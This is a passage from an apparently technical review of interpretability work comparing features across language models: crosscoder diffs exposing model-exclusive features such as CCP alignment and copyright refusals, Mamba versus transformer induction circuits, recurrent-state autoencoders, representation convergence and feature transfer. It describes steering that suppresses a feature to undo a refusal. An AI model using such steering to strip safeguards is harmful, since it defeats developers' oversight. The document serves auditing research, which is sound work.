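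| ChatGPT identity | gpt-oss-20b | Amplifying it makes the model mention ChatGPT |

The evidence is strongest for the CCP feature because amplifying it and suppressing it both change Qwen's output, at strengths close to those that occur naturally. On a scale where 1 is the feature's highest strength in the training text, suppressing it at −1.5 was enough to turn Qwen's refusal to discuss 4 June 1989 into an account of the protests and the military response. The feature must therefore affect what Qwen normally does.

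The American exceptionalism feature passes only half of this test. Amplifying it can push Llama towards claims of American exceptionalism, but that does not show that the feature influences Llama's ordinary answers. The evidence for the ChatGPT feature is weaker still, because gpt-oss-20b mentioned ChatGPT reliably only after its text had started to become incoherent.

All of these features received the maximum exclusivity score, and steering with them had almost no effect in the other model of the pair. The DFC gives an exclusive feature no decoder vector in the other model, so the steering test presumably also used the stitching map. If so, poor translation by that map could explain both results.

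The researchers also checked whether the features reappeared when they retrained the DFC on Llama and Qwen. They ran it three times with 5% partitions and different seeds, once with 3% partitions and once with 1%:

| Exclusive feature | Runs in which it appeared |
|---|---|
| CCP alignment | 5 of 5 |
| American exceptionalism | 4 of 5 |
| China's lending to developing countries | 3 of 5 |
| Hong Kong's political status | 2 of 5 |
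| Taiwan's relations with China | 2 of 5 |
| Origins of COVID-19 | 1 of 5 |
| Native American history | 1 of 5 |

The first two rows are encouraging, given how often SAE features fail to recur across seeds. But the researchers compared the features' descriptions, which vary between runs. The CCP feature is about Chinese dissidents and persecuted religious groups in one run, and about authoritarian and communist governments in general in another. In the 3% run, the feature counted as American exceptionalism is about persuasive political rhetoric. Matching the features by when they fire would be a stricter test.

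A standard crosscoder found only a broad feature for authoritarian governments on the Qwen side, and 1,897 other features ranked as more exclusive. An auditor who read only the top thousand features would have missed this one.

### What the other exclusive features represent

Jiralerspong and Bricken state plainly that most of the exclusive features don't capture meaningful differences in behaviour. They recommend the DFC as a way to find candidates that need further checks. Their appendix shows how many candidates there are:

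| Model | Exclusive features still active | Active and interpretable | Flagged for closer study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 5,929 | 5,129 | 251 |
| Llama 3.1 | 5,178 | 4,133 | 351 |
| DeepSeek model | 6,505 | 5,376 | 185 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 6,532 | 5,455 | 276 |

The main results describe eight of the interpretable exclusive features, or about one in every 2,500. The eight include separate Qwen features for Hong Kong, Taiwan and Chinese lending.

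Claude chose the flagged features by reading their descriptions, and most concern general safety topics. In Llama, 141 of the 351 flagged features are about sexual content and 96 are about violence, partly because the instructions asked Claude to look for harmful content and listed both topics. The flagged features are therefore not a representative sample of the differences between the models.

Many of the "exclusive" features come in pairs, one in each model's exclusive partition. Both Qwen and Llama have them for hacking, explicit sexual content, medical misinformation and attempts to bypass safety rules, and the two models refuse similar requests. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the models may produce the same behaviour through different internal mechanisms. A simpler possibility is that the shared partition ran out of room, as in the example of the 100-place dictionary. Correlating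 the features of the two exclusive partitions would help to distinguish these explanations, because features for the same concept should fire on the same text.

The political features don't come in such pairs. The researchers found no Llama-exclusive feature for Chinese government narratives and no Qwen-exclusive feature for American exceptionalism.

### Why 90% shared is not a finding

A DFC with 5% partitions designates 90% of its dictionary as shared, however similar or different the models are. Trained on two copies of the same model, it would still reserve about 6,550 features for each copy. Some of those features might stop firing, but the rest would look like differences between identical models.

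A control could show how many to expect. *ChronoLens* (2026), which uses crosscoders to study how language changes, trains a null crosscoder on data with no systematic difference between the conditions. It accepts a split into shared and specific features only if the real crosscoder finds at least twice as many specific features as the null one. A DFC's partitions have a fixed size, so a comparison with a null DFC would have to use another measure, such as the share of exclusive features that score 5. The null DFC could be trained on two models that differ only in their random seed.

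Two later studies give better evidence of how much different models have in common. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary on four base models of about a billion parameters each, from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but they all use the same features. In half of the training steps, a single model determines which features are active, so the dictionary also works when only one model is available.

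This dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance in the models' activations, compared with 83.1% for SAEs trained on each model separately. An ordinary crosscoder explained only 57.4%, mainly because it did badly on Gemma. The dictionary could also reconstruct one model's activations from feature strengths computed on another, explaining 75% of the variance on average. It was trained directly to do this, but it could not have succeeded on new text unless the models had a lot in common.

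*One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) reaches a similar result by a different method. It maps several models' activations into a common space and trains one SAE there, with 32 features active at a time. For matching text, the sets of active features in any two models had a Jaccard similarity of about 0.6. Two sets of 32 that share $m$ features have a Jaccard similarity of $m/(64-m)$, so the models shared about 24 of their 32 active features. The similarity was no lower for OLMo, whose activations were not used to train the SAE.

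Neither result rules out important features that exist in only one model. Variance mostly reflects features that are common or strong, so a dictionary could miss a rarely active feature, such as one for Tiananmen Square, and still explain almost as much variance.

### Separating architecture from training

The crosscoder comparisons vary different things:

| Comparison | Architecture | Training |
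|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 | nearly the same | different |
| gpt-oss-20b and the DeepSeek model | MoE and dense | different |
| A Qwen2.5 model before and after tool training | the same | differs only in fine-tuning |
| The MoE and dense model of Chaudhari and colleagues | MoE and dense | same text |

"Cross-architecture" in the title of Jiralerspong and Bricken's paper is somewhat misleading for the first pair of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3. They come from different companies and have different tokenizers, but both are dense transformers with a 4,096-dimensional residual stream. Their small design differences are unlikely to explain the opinions in their outputs about Taiwan or American greatness.

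In the second pair, the architectures differ, but so do the developers, the data, the tokenizers and the total number of parameters. The content of the features still suggests that the differences come from training. A model can only learn the name ChatGPT from text. The copyright feature appears to reflect a rule that gpt-oss-20b learned, because the model mentions one in the reasoning it writes before an answer. When asked for lines from a Taylor Swift song, it wrote, "According to policy, we must refuse."

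The CCP feature appeared in the Chinese models whether they were compared with a dense model or an MoE. This suggests that it depends on how the Chinese models were trained rather than on the architecture of the comparison model. This is weaker evidence of replication, however, because the DeepSeek model started from the same base model as Qwen3-8B, so both could have inherited the feature from Alibaba's original training.

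Training alone can produce exclusive features. In *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature*, Shportko, Bhokare and colleagues (2026) used DFCs to compare Qwen2.5-3B with an architecturally identical version fine-tuned by reinforcement learning to call external tools. Steering the fine-tuned model with one of its exclusive features raised the share of prompts on which it named a correct tool by 65 percentage points. With a standard crosscoder, a similar gain took 33 features. The test used only 40 prompts, but the low end of the confidence interval is still 48 points.

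Two results from the same study by Shportko and colleagues limit what the partitions can show. First, the DFC's exclusive features formed clearly separate groups, but the most skewed features from a standard crosscoder with the same settings were thoroughly mixed with the rest, so the separation came from the DFC's design. Second, an exclusive partition can concentrate a difference between two models without containing all of it, since the shared features also carried some of the effects of fine-tuning. The original model never named a correct tool in their tests, but it did so on 6.8% of prompts after the crosscoders had reconstructed its activations.

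None of this rules out an effect of architecture. Nobody has sorted the thousands of unexplained exclusive features in gpt-oss-20b, and some may exist because it is an MoE. Architecture might also affect whether a model represents a learned behaviour along one direction or several. Later crosscoder studies have mostly not addressed this, because many of them, such as *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), compare a model with its own fine-tuned version.

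The results also don't show which stage of training is responsible, and Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about it. In Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026), a post about the study, they write that such behaviours could come from deliberate decisions by the developers or emerge unintentionally from the data. Researchers could repeat the comparison on the base versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, which are public and have had no instruction training. If the CCP feature is already exclusive to Qwen's base model and has the same effect there, the original training text is probably enough to explain it. If the feature appears only in the finished model, later training is the more likely cause.

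## What differs inside the models when their features match?

A transformer and a Mamba can produce the same feature through different computations. The best-studied case is induction, in which a model that has read "A B" earlier in a text predicts B when A appears again. In a transformer, two attention heads in different layers do this together. Mamba can do it within a single layer, using its recurrent state, which an SAE trained on the residual stream does not cover. A recent method finds features inside such states, but almost none of them recur across training runs, so they can't yet be matched with anything in a transformer.

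### Induction with two attention heads

Suppose a story introduces a character called Mira Zell and later mentions "Mira" again. The surname is invented, so the model can't have memorized it and has to find it earlier in the text. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (Okpekpe and Orvieto, 2025) describes the circuit that transformers use. A previous-token head copies information about each token into the vector of the next one, so the vector at "Zell" also records that "Mira" came before it. In a later layer, an induction head at the second "Mira" attends mostly to tokens that followed "Mira" before, in this case "Zell", and raises that token's logit, the raw score that determines its probability.

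The intermediate result, "the previous token was Mira", passes through the residual stream between the two layers. An SAE trained there could therefore have a feature for it.

### Tracing induction in Mamba

Wang and colleagues traced the same behaviour in Mamba-130M with a technique called path patching. They ran the model on a clean sequence, "A B … A", and on a corrupted one, "A B′ … A". They then replaced one activation in the clean run with its counterpart from the corrupted run and let the change reach the output only along chosen paths. If the logit of B fell sharply, that activation had carried information about B. They used 128 random sequences for each condition, with the two As between 8 and 128 tokens apart, and worked backwards from the prediction:

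1. They patched the recurrent state of each layer just before the second A. In layer 17, this lowered B's logit by 8 to 10. If the other logits stay the same, a drop of 8 divides the odds of B by about 3,000.
2. They patched the input to layer 17's state at one position at a time. The token *after* B mattered most, with a drop of 9 to 17. Patching at B itself changed almost nothing.
3. They patched the inputs to the convolution that blends each token with the few before it. Patching at B lowered the logit by 9 to 15. When they corrupted A instead, patching at A lowered it by 8 to 11.

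The convolution therefore combines A and B at the token after B, and the layer writes the result to its state. When A appears again, the layer retrieves B from that state.

Layers other than 17 also contribute. Patching layer 20, where Mohan and colleagues located their bottleneck, caused a drop of up to 2 logits. Wang and colleagues describe the other layers as mostly irrelevant, but patching layer 12 caused a drop of about 2 logits when the As were 64 or 128 tokens apart, more than patching layer 20 did at those distances.

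| Step | Transformer | Mamba-130M |
|---|---|---|
| Join A with B | previous-token head, at B | convolution in layer 17, at the token after B |
| Keep the pair | keys and values stored for every token | fixed-size state of layer 17 |
| Retrieve B | induction head in a later layer | readout from the same state |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the two models implement the same induction algorithm. That is fair at the level of the table's left-hand column, but they acknowledge that they have not measured the similarity. Their description of the stored pair as a key and a value is also an interpretation, because path patching shows where information travels but not how the state represents it.

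Both models could have a residual-stream feature for "Zell comes next" at the second "Mira", and the two features would match well. But only the transformer has to pass the intermediate result, that the previous token was "Mira", through its residual stream. In Mamba, this result can go from the convolution to the state without leaving the block. Some of it may still reach the residual stream, because the block's output at each token includes a direct contribution from the convolution, but the circuit doesn't need that. The transformer's feature for the intermediate result could therefore lack a match in Mamba's residual stream, even though Mamba performs the same task. Nobody has checked this with SAEs.

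### Why does the information arrive one token late?

Layer 17 writes the pair A and B to its state one token after B, although it could do so at B, where the convolution already covers both tokens. Wang and colleagues call this the off-by-one pattern and say they don't know why it forms or what purpose it serves.

A few months earlier, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) had found the same delay in the larger Mamba-370M. Their paper, *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, studies sentences such as "Anna, Ben and Clara went to the park. Ben and Anna gave a ball to", where the model should predict "Clara". Layer 39 is a bottleneck for this task, and its convolution shifts each name forward by one position before it enters the state.

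They confirmed this by editing the input to the state at the token after a name. They averaged that input over many sentences for each name, then subtracted one name's average and added another's. The model switched to the desired answer more than 95% of the time. Wang and colleagues saw the delay on this task in Mamba-130M too. The transformer circuit has no such delay at this step. According to *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), the transformer's "name mover" heads attend from the final "to" directly to the name they copy.

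Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found that a name of several tokens enters Mamba's state after its first token. If the delay served to detect whether a name continues into another token, the name should enter after its last. A need to join neighbouring tokens doesn't explain the delay well either, since a single-token name like "Clara" is already complete.

The short reach of Mamba's convolution may limit the delay to one token, though it would not explain why there is a delay at all. In Mamba-370M, the convolution gives zero weight to the oldest of its four positions, probably because of a bug in the training code, so it covers only the current token and the two before it. If Mamba-130M has the same fault, the token after B is the last position from which its convolution can reach A.

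### Does the architecture determine the circuit?

Pretrained models differ in many ways, so Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, trained small models from scratch on one task. Each sequence lists 32 pairs of keys and values and then repeats one key, and the model must give the matching value. They corrupted the relevant key, which ruined the prediction, and then restored the clean activation at a single position between the model's two layers. These are the probabilities of the correct answer in their largest models:

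| Model | Clean | Key corrupted | Restored at the value | Restored at the repeated key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 100% | 4.8% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.4% | 90.3% |

After its first layer, the attention model has stored the key's information at the value's position, where an induction head can use it. After Mamba's first layer, the information needed for the answer is already at the repeated key, so that layer must have both joined the key to its value and retrieved the value. The two models therefore use different circuits to produce similar behaviour, with accuracies of 100% and about 91%.

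Arora and colleagues then looked inside the Mamba layers. The convolution moved the key's information, but in only one of the trained models was it moved to the value, where a transformer would put it. This is consistent with the off-by-one pattern. Yet Mamba could also learn the task with a convolution only two tokens wide. At the token after the value, a window that narrow doesn't reach the key, so the model must combine the key and value some other way, most simply at the value. The delay seems to come from training rather than from the requirements of the task.

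Okpekpe and Orvieto provide more direct evidence that a convolution can replace the previous-token head. A one-layer transformer did no better than guessing on a similar task with several queries, but it solved the task once they added a convolution. A well-tuned one-layer Mamba also solved it.

Arora and colleagues report that Mamba fails to learn recall without its convolution, while Okpekpe and Orvieto find that Mamba's performance is robust to removing it. Okpekpe and Orvieto also show that Mamba succeeds only within a narrow range of learning rates, which earlier studies could easily have missed. But Arora and colleagues tried a wide range of learning rates, so the disagreement could instead come from the difference between the two studies' tasks.

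A second task in the study by Arora and colleagues shows that a model's circuit depends on the data and on small design choices, as well as on whether the model has attention. In this task, a key and its value need not be next to each other, which is closer to natural language. Mamba again used its convolution when it had one. Without the convolution, it still learned the task, using a two-layer mechanism like a transformer's.

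### What the recurrent state holds

In *Characterizing Mamba's Selective Memory using Auto-Encoders*, Hossain, Logan and colleagues (2025) measured how much of a text can be recovered from Mamba's memory. They fed text to a pretrained Mamba and trained a second Mamba to reconstruct it from the first model's recurrent and convolution states. Together the two models form an autoencoder, but it is not sparse and doesn't look for features. A score of 100 means a perfect copy. With the 130-million-parameter model, the score was 98.6 for passages of four tokens and 66.6 for passages of 256.

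Numbers and names of organizations were lost especially often. In news text, 51% of numbers were missing from the copies made with the smallest model and 23% from those made with a model of 1.4 billion parameters. Some of these losses may have occurred because the second model failed to read information that the state does contain, so the figures are upper limits on how much information Mamba's state loses. They still suggest that the state retains information selectively, unlike a transformer's memory.

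### Finding features in the state

*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) trained sparse autoencoders on the recurrent state itself. Its main experiments use Qwen3.5-0.8B, a hybrid model with recurrent layers called Gated DeltaNet. Each head in these layers has a matrix as its state. At each token, the head reduces the old contents and then adds a write of the form $k_t v_t^\top$, the outer product of a key and a value.

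Each write is a matrix of rank 1. With $k = (1, 2)$ and $v = (3, 1)$, for example, its rows are $(3, 1)$ and $(6, 2)$. A later token reads it with a query $q$ and gets back $(k \cdot q)\,v$. The query $(1, 0)$ returns the value $(3, 1)$ unchanged, and $(2, -1)$ returns zero because it is at right angles to the key.

WriteSAE requires every feature to be a rank-1 matrix, the same form as a single write to the 128 × 128 state, so one feature can replace one write. An ordinary SAE could treat the state as a list of 16,384 numbers, but its decoder vectors would generally not have this form.

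That makes a causal test possible. At positions where features fire, Young replaced the model's own write with the strongest feature, scaled by its strength, and ran the rest of the model as usual. At 92.4% of 4,851 positions, taken from one head in each of three layers, the prediction was closer to the original than when Young deleted the write. In Mamba-2-370M, with features adapted to that model's writes, the figure was 88.1%. Random features of the same strength usually did worse than deletion, so the direction of the learned features matters.

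A replacement can do better than deletion and still change the model's predictions a lot, though. KL divergence measures how far a prediction is from the original, with 0 meaning no change. In layer 9, replacing the write instead of deleting it cut the median divergence from 1.09 to 0.40. In layer 1 it fell only from 2.82 to 2.07, so most of the damage remained. These effects are also surprisingly large for single writes. Young reports elsewhere that deleting the writes at every firing of one large group of features raised the model's prediction error by only 0.005 bits per token, and doesn't reconcile the two results.

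An ordinary flattened SAE did as well as WriteSAE in Gated DeltaNet. When Young reduced the flattened SAE's reconstruction to its main rank-1 component, that component beat deletion on 91.4% of positions in layer 9, compared with 91.3% for WriteSAE. WriteSAE's special shape did help in Mamba-2, where it scored 83% in an earlier test and the flattened SAE scored 76%.

### Are these the model's own writes?

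For each architecture, Young also measured the cosine similarity between features and the writes they might replace. The medians below cover only the better-aligned group of features in each model:

| Model | Median cosine with the model's writes | Replacement beats deletion |
|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet, 1.3B | 0.997 | 48% |
| Gated DeltaNet in Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.262 | 92% |
| RWKV-7, 1.5B | 0.180 | 45% |
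| Gated DeltaNet in Qwen3.5-4B | 0.152 | 48% |
| Mamba-2, 370M | 0.058 | 88% |

A feature with a cosine of 0.262 can account for at most 0.262², or about 7%, of a write's squared size. For Mamba-2, the same calculation gives 0.3%. Both cosines are above the roughly 0.01 expected from random matrices of this size, but the features are far from copies of the writes.

Close alignment doesn't predict successful replacement either. The best-aligned features, which were six in DeltaNet, did no better than chance, while the poorly aligned features in Mamba-2 nearly always beat deletion. Young suggests that DeltaNet fails because it has no gate to let old contents fade, so its features match the average of many past writes rather than the current write.

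Young attributes the ordering of Gated DeltaNet, RWKV-7 and Mamba-2 to the shapes of their writes, and classes Mamba-2's as diagonal rather than rank 1. This explanation is doubtful. In Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's equations for the original Mamba, each token's write is also an outer product of one factor for the channels and one for the state's slots. The models also differ in size and training, and Young tested few heads in most of them.

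Four failures appear in the paper's discussion. Replacement does no better than chance in Qwen3.5-4B, even though that SAE reconstructs the state more accurately than the smaller model's. Features of rank 2 bring almost no improvement. The other two concern a formula for how adding a feature to the state changes the logit of a later token. In slightly different notation, it is

$$\Delta \ell \approx G\,(\hat{k}_i \cdot q)\,(\hat{v}_i \cdot u)$$

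where $\hat{k}_i$ and $\hat{v}_i$ are the feature's key and value parts, $q$ is the later token's query and $u$ is the output vector of the predicted token. $G$ is the share of the write that survives until then. The formula explained 98% of the variation in Gated DeltaNet but none in Mamba-2, and using it to steer Mamba-2's text had no effect in 3,600 trials.

Even the success in Gated DeltaNet is weaker than it looks. The main text describes the formula as having no fitted parameters, but according to the appendix, $G$ was fitted to the measured effects. In a separate test of single edits, the formula predicted the direction of the change 85% of the time, but the predicted and actual sizes correlated at only 0.16. Steering did work for target tokens that the model had initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th. With three strong edits, they appeared in every continuation, up from a third.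 The overall success rate of 25% across four equally large groups of targets implies that the other three groups had no successes.

The results for RWKV-7 and DeltaNet are not among the four failures. Young writes in the conclusion that RWKV-7's features still beat deletion, which contradicts the reported 45%.

The most serious obstacle to comparing architectures is that under 1% of specific features recurred between seeds. Young required a cosine above 0.9, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found at a threshold of 0.7, but it is very low. The approximate number of better- and worse-aligned features did recur. It therefore doesn't yet make sense to search another model for a state feature found in one run, such as the one that fires on delimiters near list numbers.

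### What would be the counterpart in a transformer?

Young does not study ordinary attention, but the mathematics suggests that one write to a recurrent state corresponds to one token's key-value pair in one attention head. The head stores a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ for every token. Without the softmax that turns scores into weights, a query $q$ would return $\sum_j (q \cdot k_j)\,v_j$. Reading the matrix $\sum_j k_j v_j^\top$ with $q$ gives the same result, and each token's pair adds one term to that matrix.

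Transformers and recurrent layers write key-value pairs in similar ways but store them differently. A transformer keeps the pairs separate, while a recurrent layer adds them together in a fixed-size matrix and lets them fade or overwrites them. *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall* (2024) uses this difference to explain why copying long sequences is easy for transformers and hard for state-space models. *Transformers are SSMs* (2024), which introduces Mamba-2, likewise links recurrent models' difficulty with looking up phone book entries to their finite state. A feature of the whole recurrent state, which may combine traces of many tokens, has no obvious counterpart in a transformer.

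Another option is to compare what the models read rather than what they store. Okpekpe and Orvieto show how to write a state-space layer in the form of attention. If the state were a single number, the weight of token $j$ in the output at a later token $i$ would be

$$C_i\,A_i A_{i-1} \cdots A_{j+1}\,B_j$$

where $B_j$ controls what token $j$ writes, each $A$ is the share of the state that survives one step, and $C_i$ controls the readout. With $B_j = 2$, $C_i = 1$ and every $A$ at 0.8, a token three steps back has a weight of 2 × 0.8³ ≈ 1.02. Such weights can be set beside a transformer's attention weights without matching the two models' axes.

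When a transformer stores the name "Clara", the key-value pair it uses belongs to the token "Clara", but Mamba writes the name at the next token. Features for storing this name would therefore fire one token apart, so either comparison has to shift one model's activations by one token before matching.

A hybrid model allows a cleaner test than two separate models because its layers share the same training data and residual stream. Qwen3.5, for example, has both attention and Gated DeltaNet layers, so researchers could train one dictionary on its key-value pairs and another on its recurrent writes. But they would first need state features that recur across random seeds.

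## What can be inferred about features in undisclosed frontier models?

A closed frontier model probably has features for common words, grammar and widely discussed subjects, because the models that researchers have compared share many of these. This evidence isn't enough to infer which rarer features it has or how it computes any of them. Outsiders can't find out by matching features either, because every matching method needs activations from both models.

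### What is public about large models

DeepSeek released the weights of its V4 models in April 2026 along with a technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). The larger model, V4-Pro, is an MoE with 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token. In each of its 61 layers, a router picks six of 384 experts for each token, and one further expert processes every token. V4-Pro also differs from the standard transformer in ways that matter for comparing features.

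The biggest change is to the residual stream. V4-Pro keeps four vectors of 7,168 numbers for each token instead of one. If $X_l$ is a matrix with these four vectors as its rows, and $F_l$ is the layer, then

$$X_{l+1} = B_l X_l + C_l\,F_l(A_l X_l)$$

$A_l$ blends the four rows into one input for the layer, $C_l$ spreads the output back over the four rows, and $B_l$ mixes the old rows with each other. The model recomputes all three for each token. Researchers could therefore train an SAE on the layer's input, a single row, or all 28,672 numbers, and each choice might give different features.

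The sum of the four rows is the closest thing to an ordinary residual stream. DeepSeek constrains every column of $B_l$ to sum to 1, so mixing the rows leaves their total unchanged, and each layer adds a multiple of its output to that total. But an SAE trained on the sum would miss any information held in the differences between rows. For example, if one row contained a vector $v$ and another contained $-v$, they would cancel.

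V4-Pro also stores older text in compressed form. It keeps a separate memory entry for each of the last 128 tokens. For earlier tokens, some layers store one entry for every four tokens and others store one for every 128. In the first three layers, the token's identity alone determines which routed experts process it.

A developer can publish a model's design without disclosing its training data. In its model card, DeepSeek (2026) describes the pre-training data only as public information from the internet and licensed datasets. If V4 had a feature that another open model lacked, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the data or the architecture was responsible.

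Other open-weight models differ from V4 and from each other. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b is an MoE. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, which Young studied, combine attention with recurrent layers, and some are also MoEs. The flagship models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closed, meaning customers can send them text but can't download their weights. A company may build its closed models differently from its open ones, so gpt-oss-20b doesn't establish that OpenAI's flagship is an MoE. When a developer keeps a design private, outsiders can't tell which published comparison is most relevant to it.

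### The steps from small models to a closed one

Anyone who expects a closed model to have the features found in small open ones is relying on four premises:

1. Small models with different architectures share many features when they learn from the same text.
2. Much larger models still share them.
3. Models still share them when their data, tokenizers and post-training differ.
4. The closed model's design is close enough to the designs that researchers have tested.

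Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance, and treated them as independent, should be only 41% confident that all four hold.

The evidence that different architectures learn similar features is strongest for small models trained on the same text. Wang and colleagues found that Pythia's features matched Mamba's almost as well as they matched those of a second Pythia model. Most of the near-perfect matches were for single tokens, though, so it is much safer to assume that models share a feature for an opening bracket than one for an abstract idea.

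The evidence on scale is thin, because the largest models in that study had only 2.8 billion parameters. V4-Pro has about 570 times as many in total and almost 18 times as many active on each token. Similarity was higher at 2.8 billion parameters than at 160 million, which is encouraging, but two sizes aren't enough to establish a trend. A larger model can also have features that no small model has, and a search that starts from the small model's features would miss them.

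The best evidence that models with different training share features is that one dictionary could reconstruct the activations of four base models from different developers almost as well as a separate SAE for each. But the features exclusive to Llama, Qwen and gpt-oss-20b show that training can add features that other models seem to lack. These include features for censorship and refusals, which are among those an auditor would most want to find. A high average similarity between models does little to predict them.

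The premise about design is the hardest to assess. V4-Pro already differs in several ways from all the models compared, and we know this only because DeepSeek published the details. A fourfold residual stream may make no difference to which features a model learns, but the comparisons so far don't test this.

### Do models become more alike as they improve?

Extrapolating to larger models would be safer if models became more alike as they improved. Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue that they do in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024). They hypothesise that networks trained on different data, for different purposes, and even on different kinds of input such as images and text, are converging towards a shared statistical model of reality. One of several reasons they suggest is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks should narrow the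 options. Another is that larger models can represent more solutions, so they are more likely to reach the best one.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" measured the similarity of two models by the overlap between each item's nearest neighbours in both, as Ben-Artzy and Schwartz later did for transformers and Mamba. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more test tasks were also more similar to each other. On Wikipedia images and their captions, better language models were more similar to vision models.

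Two groups have since challenged this evidence. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that similarity scores can rise with model size even when the models have nothing in common. One reason is that wider models score higher by chance on centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares all the pairwise similarities between items at once. Its chance level grows with the number of dimensions divided by the number of items. The other reason is that researchers often report the best score from any pair of layers, and deeper models have more pairs.

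Their correction shuffles the items in one model, so that captions no longer belong to their images, and repeats the whole analysis many times, including the search for the best layers. If $\tau$ is the score that only 5% of shuffled runs exceed, the corrected score is

$$s_{cal} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right)$$

The correction reduces a raw score of 0.30 with $\tau = 0.20$ to 0.125. It also reduced the correlation between CKA and language model quality from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which items are close together, but not on the overall geometry.

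Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, also question the neighbour result. The original test used only 1,024 image–caption pairs, so an item's ten nearest neighbours could be quite unlike it. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models kept overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62. They also found that recent language models with better reasoning scores were no longer becoming more similar to vision models.

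Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that these studies disagree partly because some use stricter tests than others. Ten neighbours are about 1% of 1,024 items but less than a millionth of 15 million, so agreement in the larger test depends on much finer distinctions. They also think the correction for depth can overcorrect. In one family of language models, it turned a positive trend in CKA with size (0.68) into a negative one (−0.85). When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best pair, the trend among language models kept its sign after correction. They therefore consider global convergence an open question.

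*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) separates agreement on how items are related from agreement on exact distances. According to Shi and colleagues, it finds that relations converge globally as well as locally. Its global measure uses the shortest set of links that connects all the items. But when Shi and colleagues examined pairs of vision and language models, about 88% of the links shared by both models joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the global measure adds little to the local one.

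Much of this dispute is about images and text. The most relevant result for comparisons between language models comes from Koepke and colleagues, who found that six models from several families arranged detailed captions of images from the same category very similarly. Their scores on RSA, which compares the order of distances, were between 0.94 and 0.98. This is good evidence that different training still leads to similar representations of ordinary descriptions.

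However, even if models converged perfectly in this sense, their features might not match. Two SAEs trained on the same model receive identical activations, which would score 1 on every measure above, but Paulo and Belrose found that only 42% of the features matched. The hypothesis is about how a model arranges its inputs, and SAEs can divide the same arrangement into features in many ways.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the philosophical objection that similar representations may reflect accidental correlations rather than shared content. It suggests that a stronger version of the hypothesis would require examining how models use their representations in tasks.

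### What survives a transfer between two open models

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, directly tested how well one model's features work in another. They paired a smaller and a larger model from each of three families: Pythia-70M and 160M, GPT-2 small and medium, and Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each pair, they trained an affine map in each direction between the two models' residual streams, with a penalty that encouraged each map to undo the other.

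They then started a text in one model, mapped the activations across partway through, and let the other model finish the computation. The table shows the prediction error (cross-entropy loss, where lower is better):

| Pair | Small model alone | Large model alone | Small, then large | Large, then small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
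| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

Chen and colleagues describe the stitched models' performance as close to that of the originals. This is accurate for GPT-2, where the model stitched from small to medium performs about as well as the small model alone, but it overstates the result for Gemma. The Gemma model stitched from 2B to 9B predicts worse than either model alone. Its loss is 0.92 higher than the 9B model's, so its perplexity is about 2.5 times as high.

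The same maps can move a whole SAE. Let $P_\downarrow$ be the matrix that maps the large model's activations to the small model's space, and $P_\uparrow$ the matrix for the opposite direction. The transferred encoder and decoder vectors are

$$W_{enc}' = W_{enc}P_\downarrow, \qquad d_i' = P_\uparrow d_i$$

An SAE transferred from a small model to a larger one was better than a random SAE but much worse than one trained on the larger model. In Gemma 2 9B, the transferred SAE left as much as 42% of the variance unexplained. This is partly because its decoder vectors can span only as many dimensions as the small model has, which in the Pythia pair is 512 of the larger model's 768.

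The transferred SAE was more useful as a starting point for further training. In Pythia-160M, it explained about 90% of the variance with 30–50% less computation than an SAE trained from scratch. This comparison includes the computation used to train the maps but assumes the small model already has a trained SAE. With small dictionaries, training the maps took more computation than it saved.

Chen and colleagues sorted GPT-2's features by having a language model rewrite sentences with the same structure but different content, for example turning a list of fruits into a list of animals. They called a feature structural if it fired on every version and semantic if it fired on only some. Structural features transferred fairly consistently, while semantic ones tended to transfer either very well or very badly. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models use much of their extra space for increasingly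 specific meanings. If so, a small model is a poor guide to the features that represent those meanings.

Steering results were similarly uneven. Chen and colleagues transferred directions that make Gemma answer in another language, and these worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others, with better results for more common languages. Directions for following formatting instructions transferred less well. One GPT-2 feature still switched off an attention head after transfer to a larger model, by increasing the head's attention to the start of the text. But in the larger model it also had the opposite effect, activating attention, which Chen and colleagues call somewhat mysterious.

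The models in each of the three pairs share a developer and a tokenizer, which are the easiest conditions for a transfer. Jiralerspong and Bricken translated a sycophancy direction from Llama to Qwen, which shows that a transfer can also work between companies' models, but they had full access to both.

### What could carry over to a closed model

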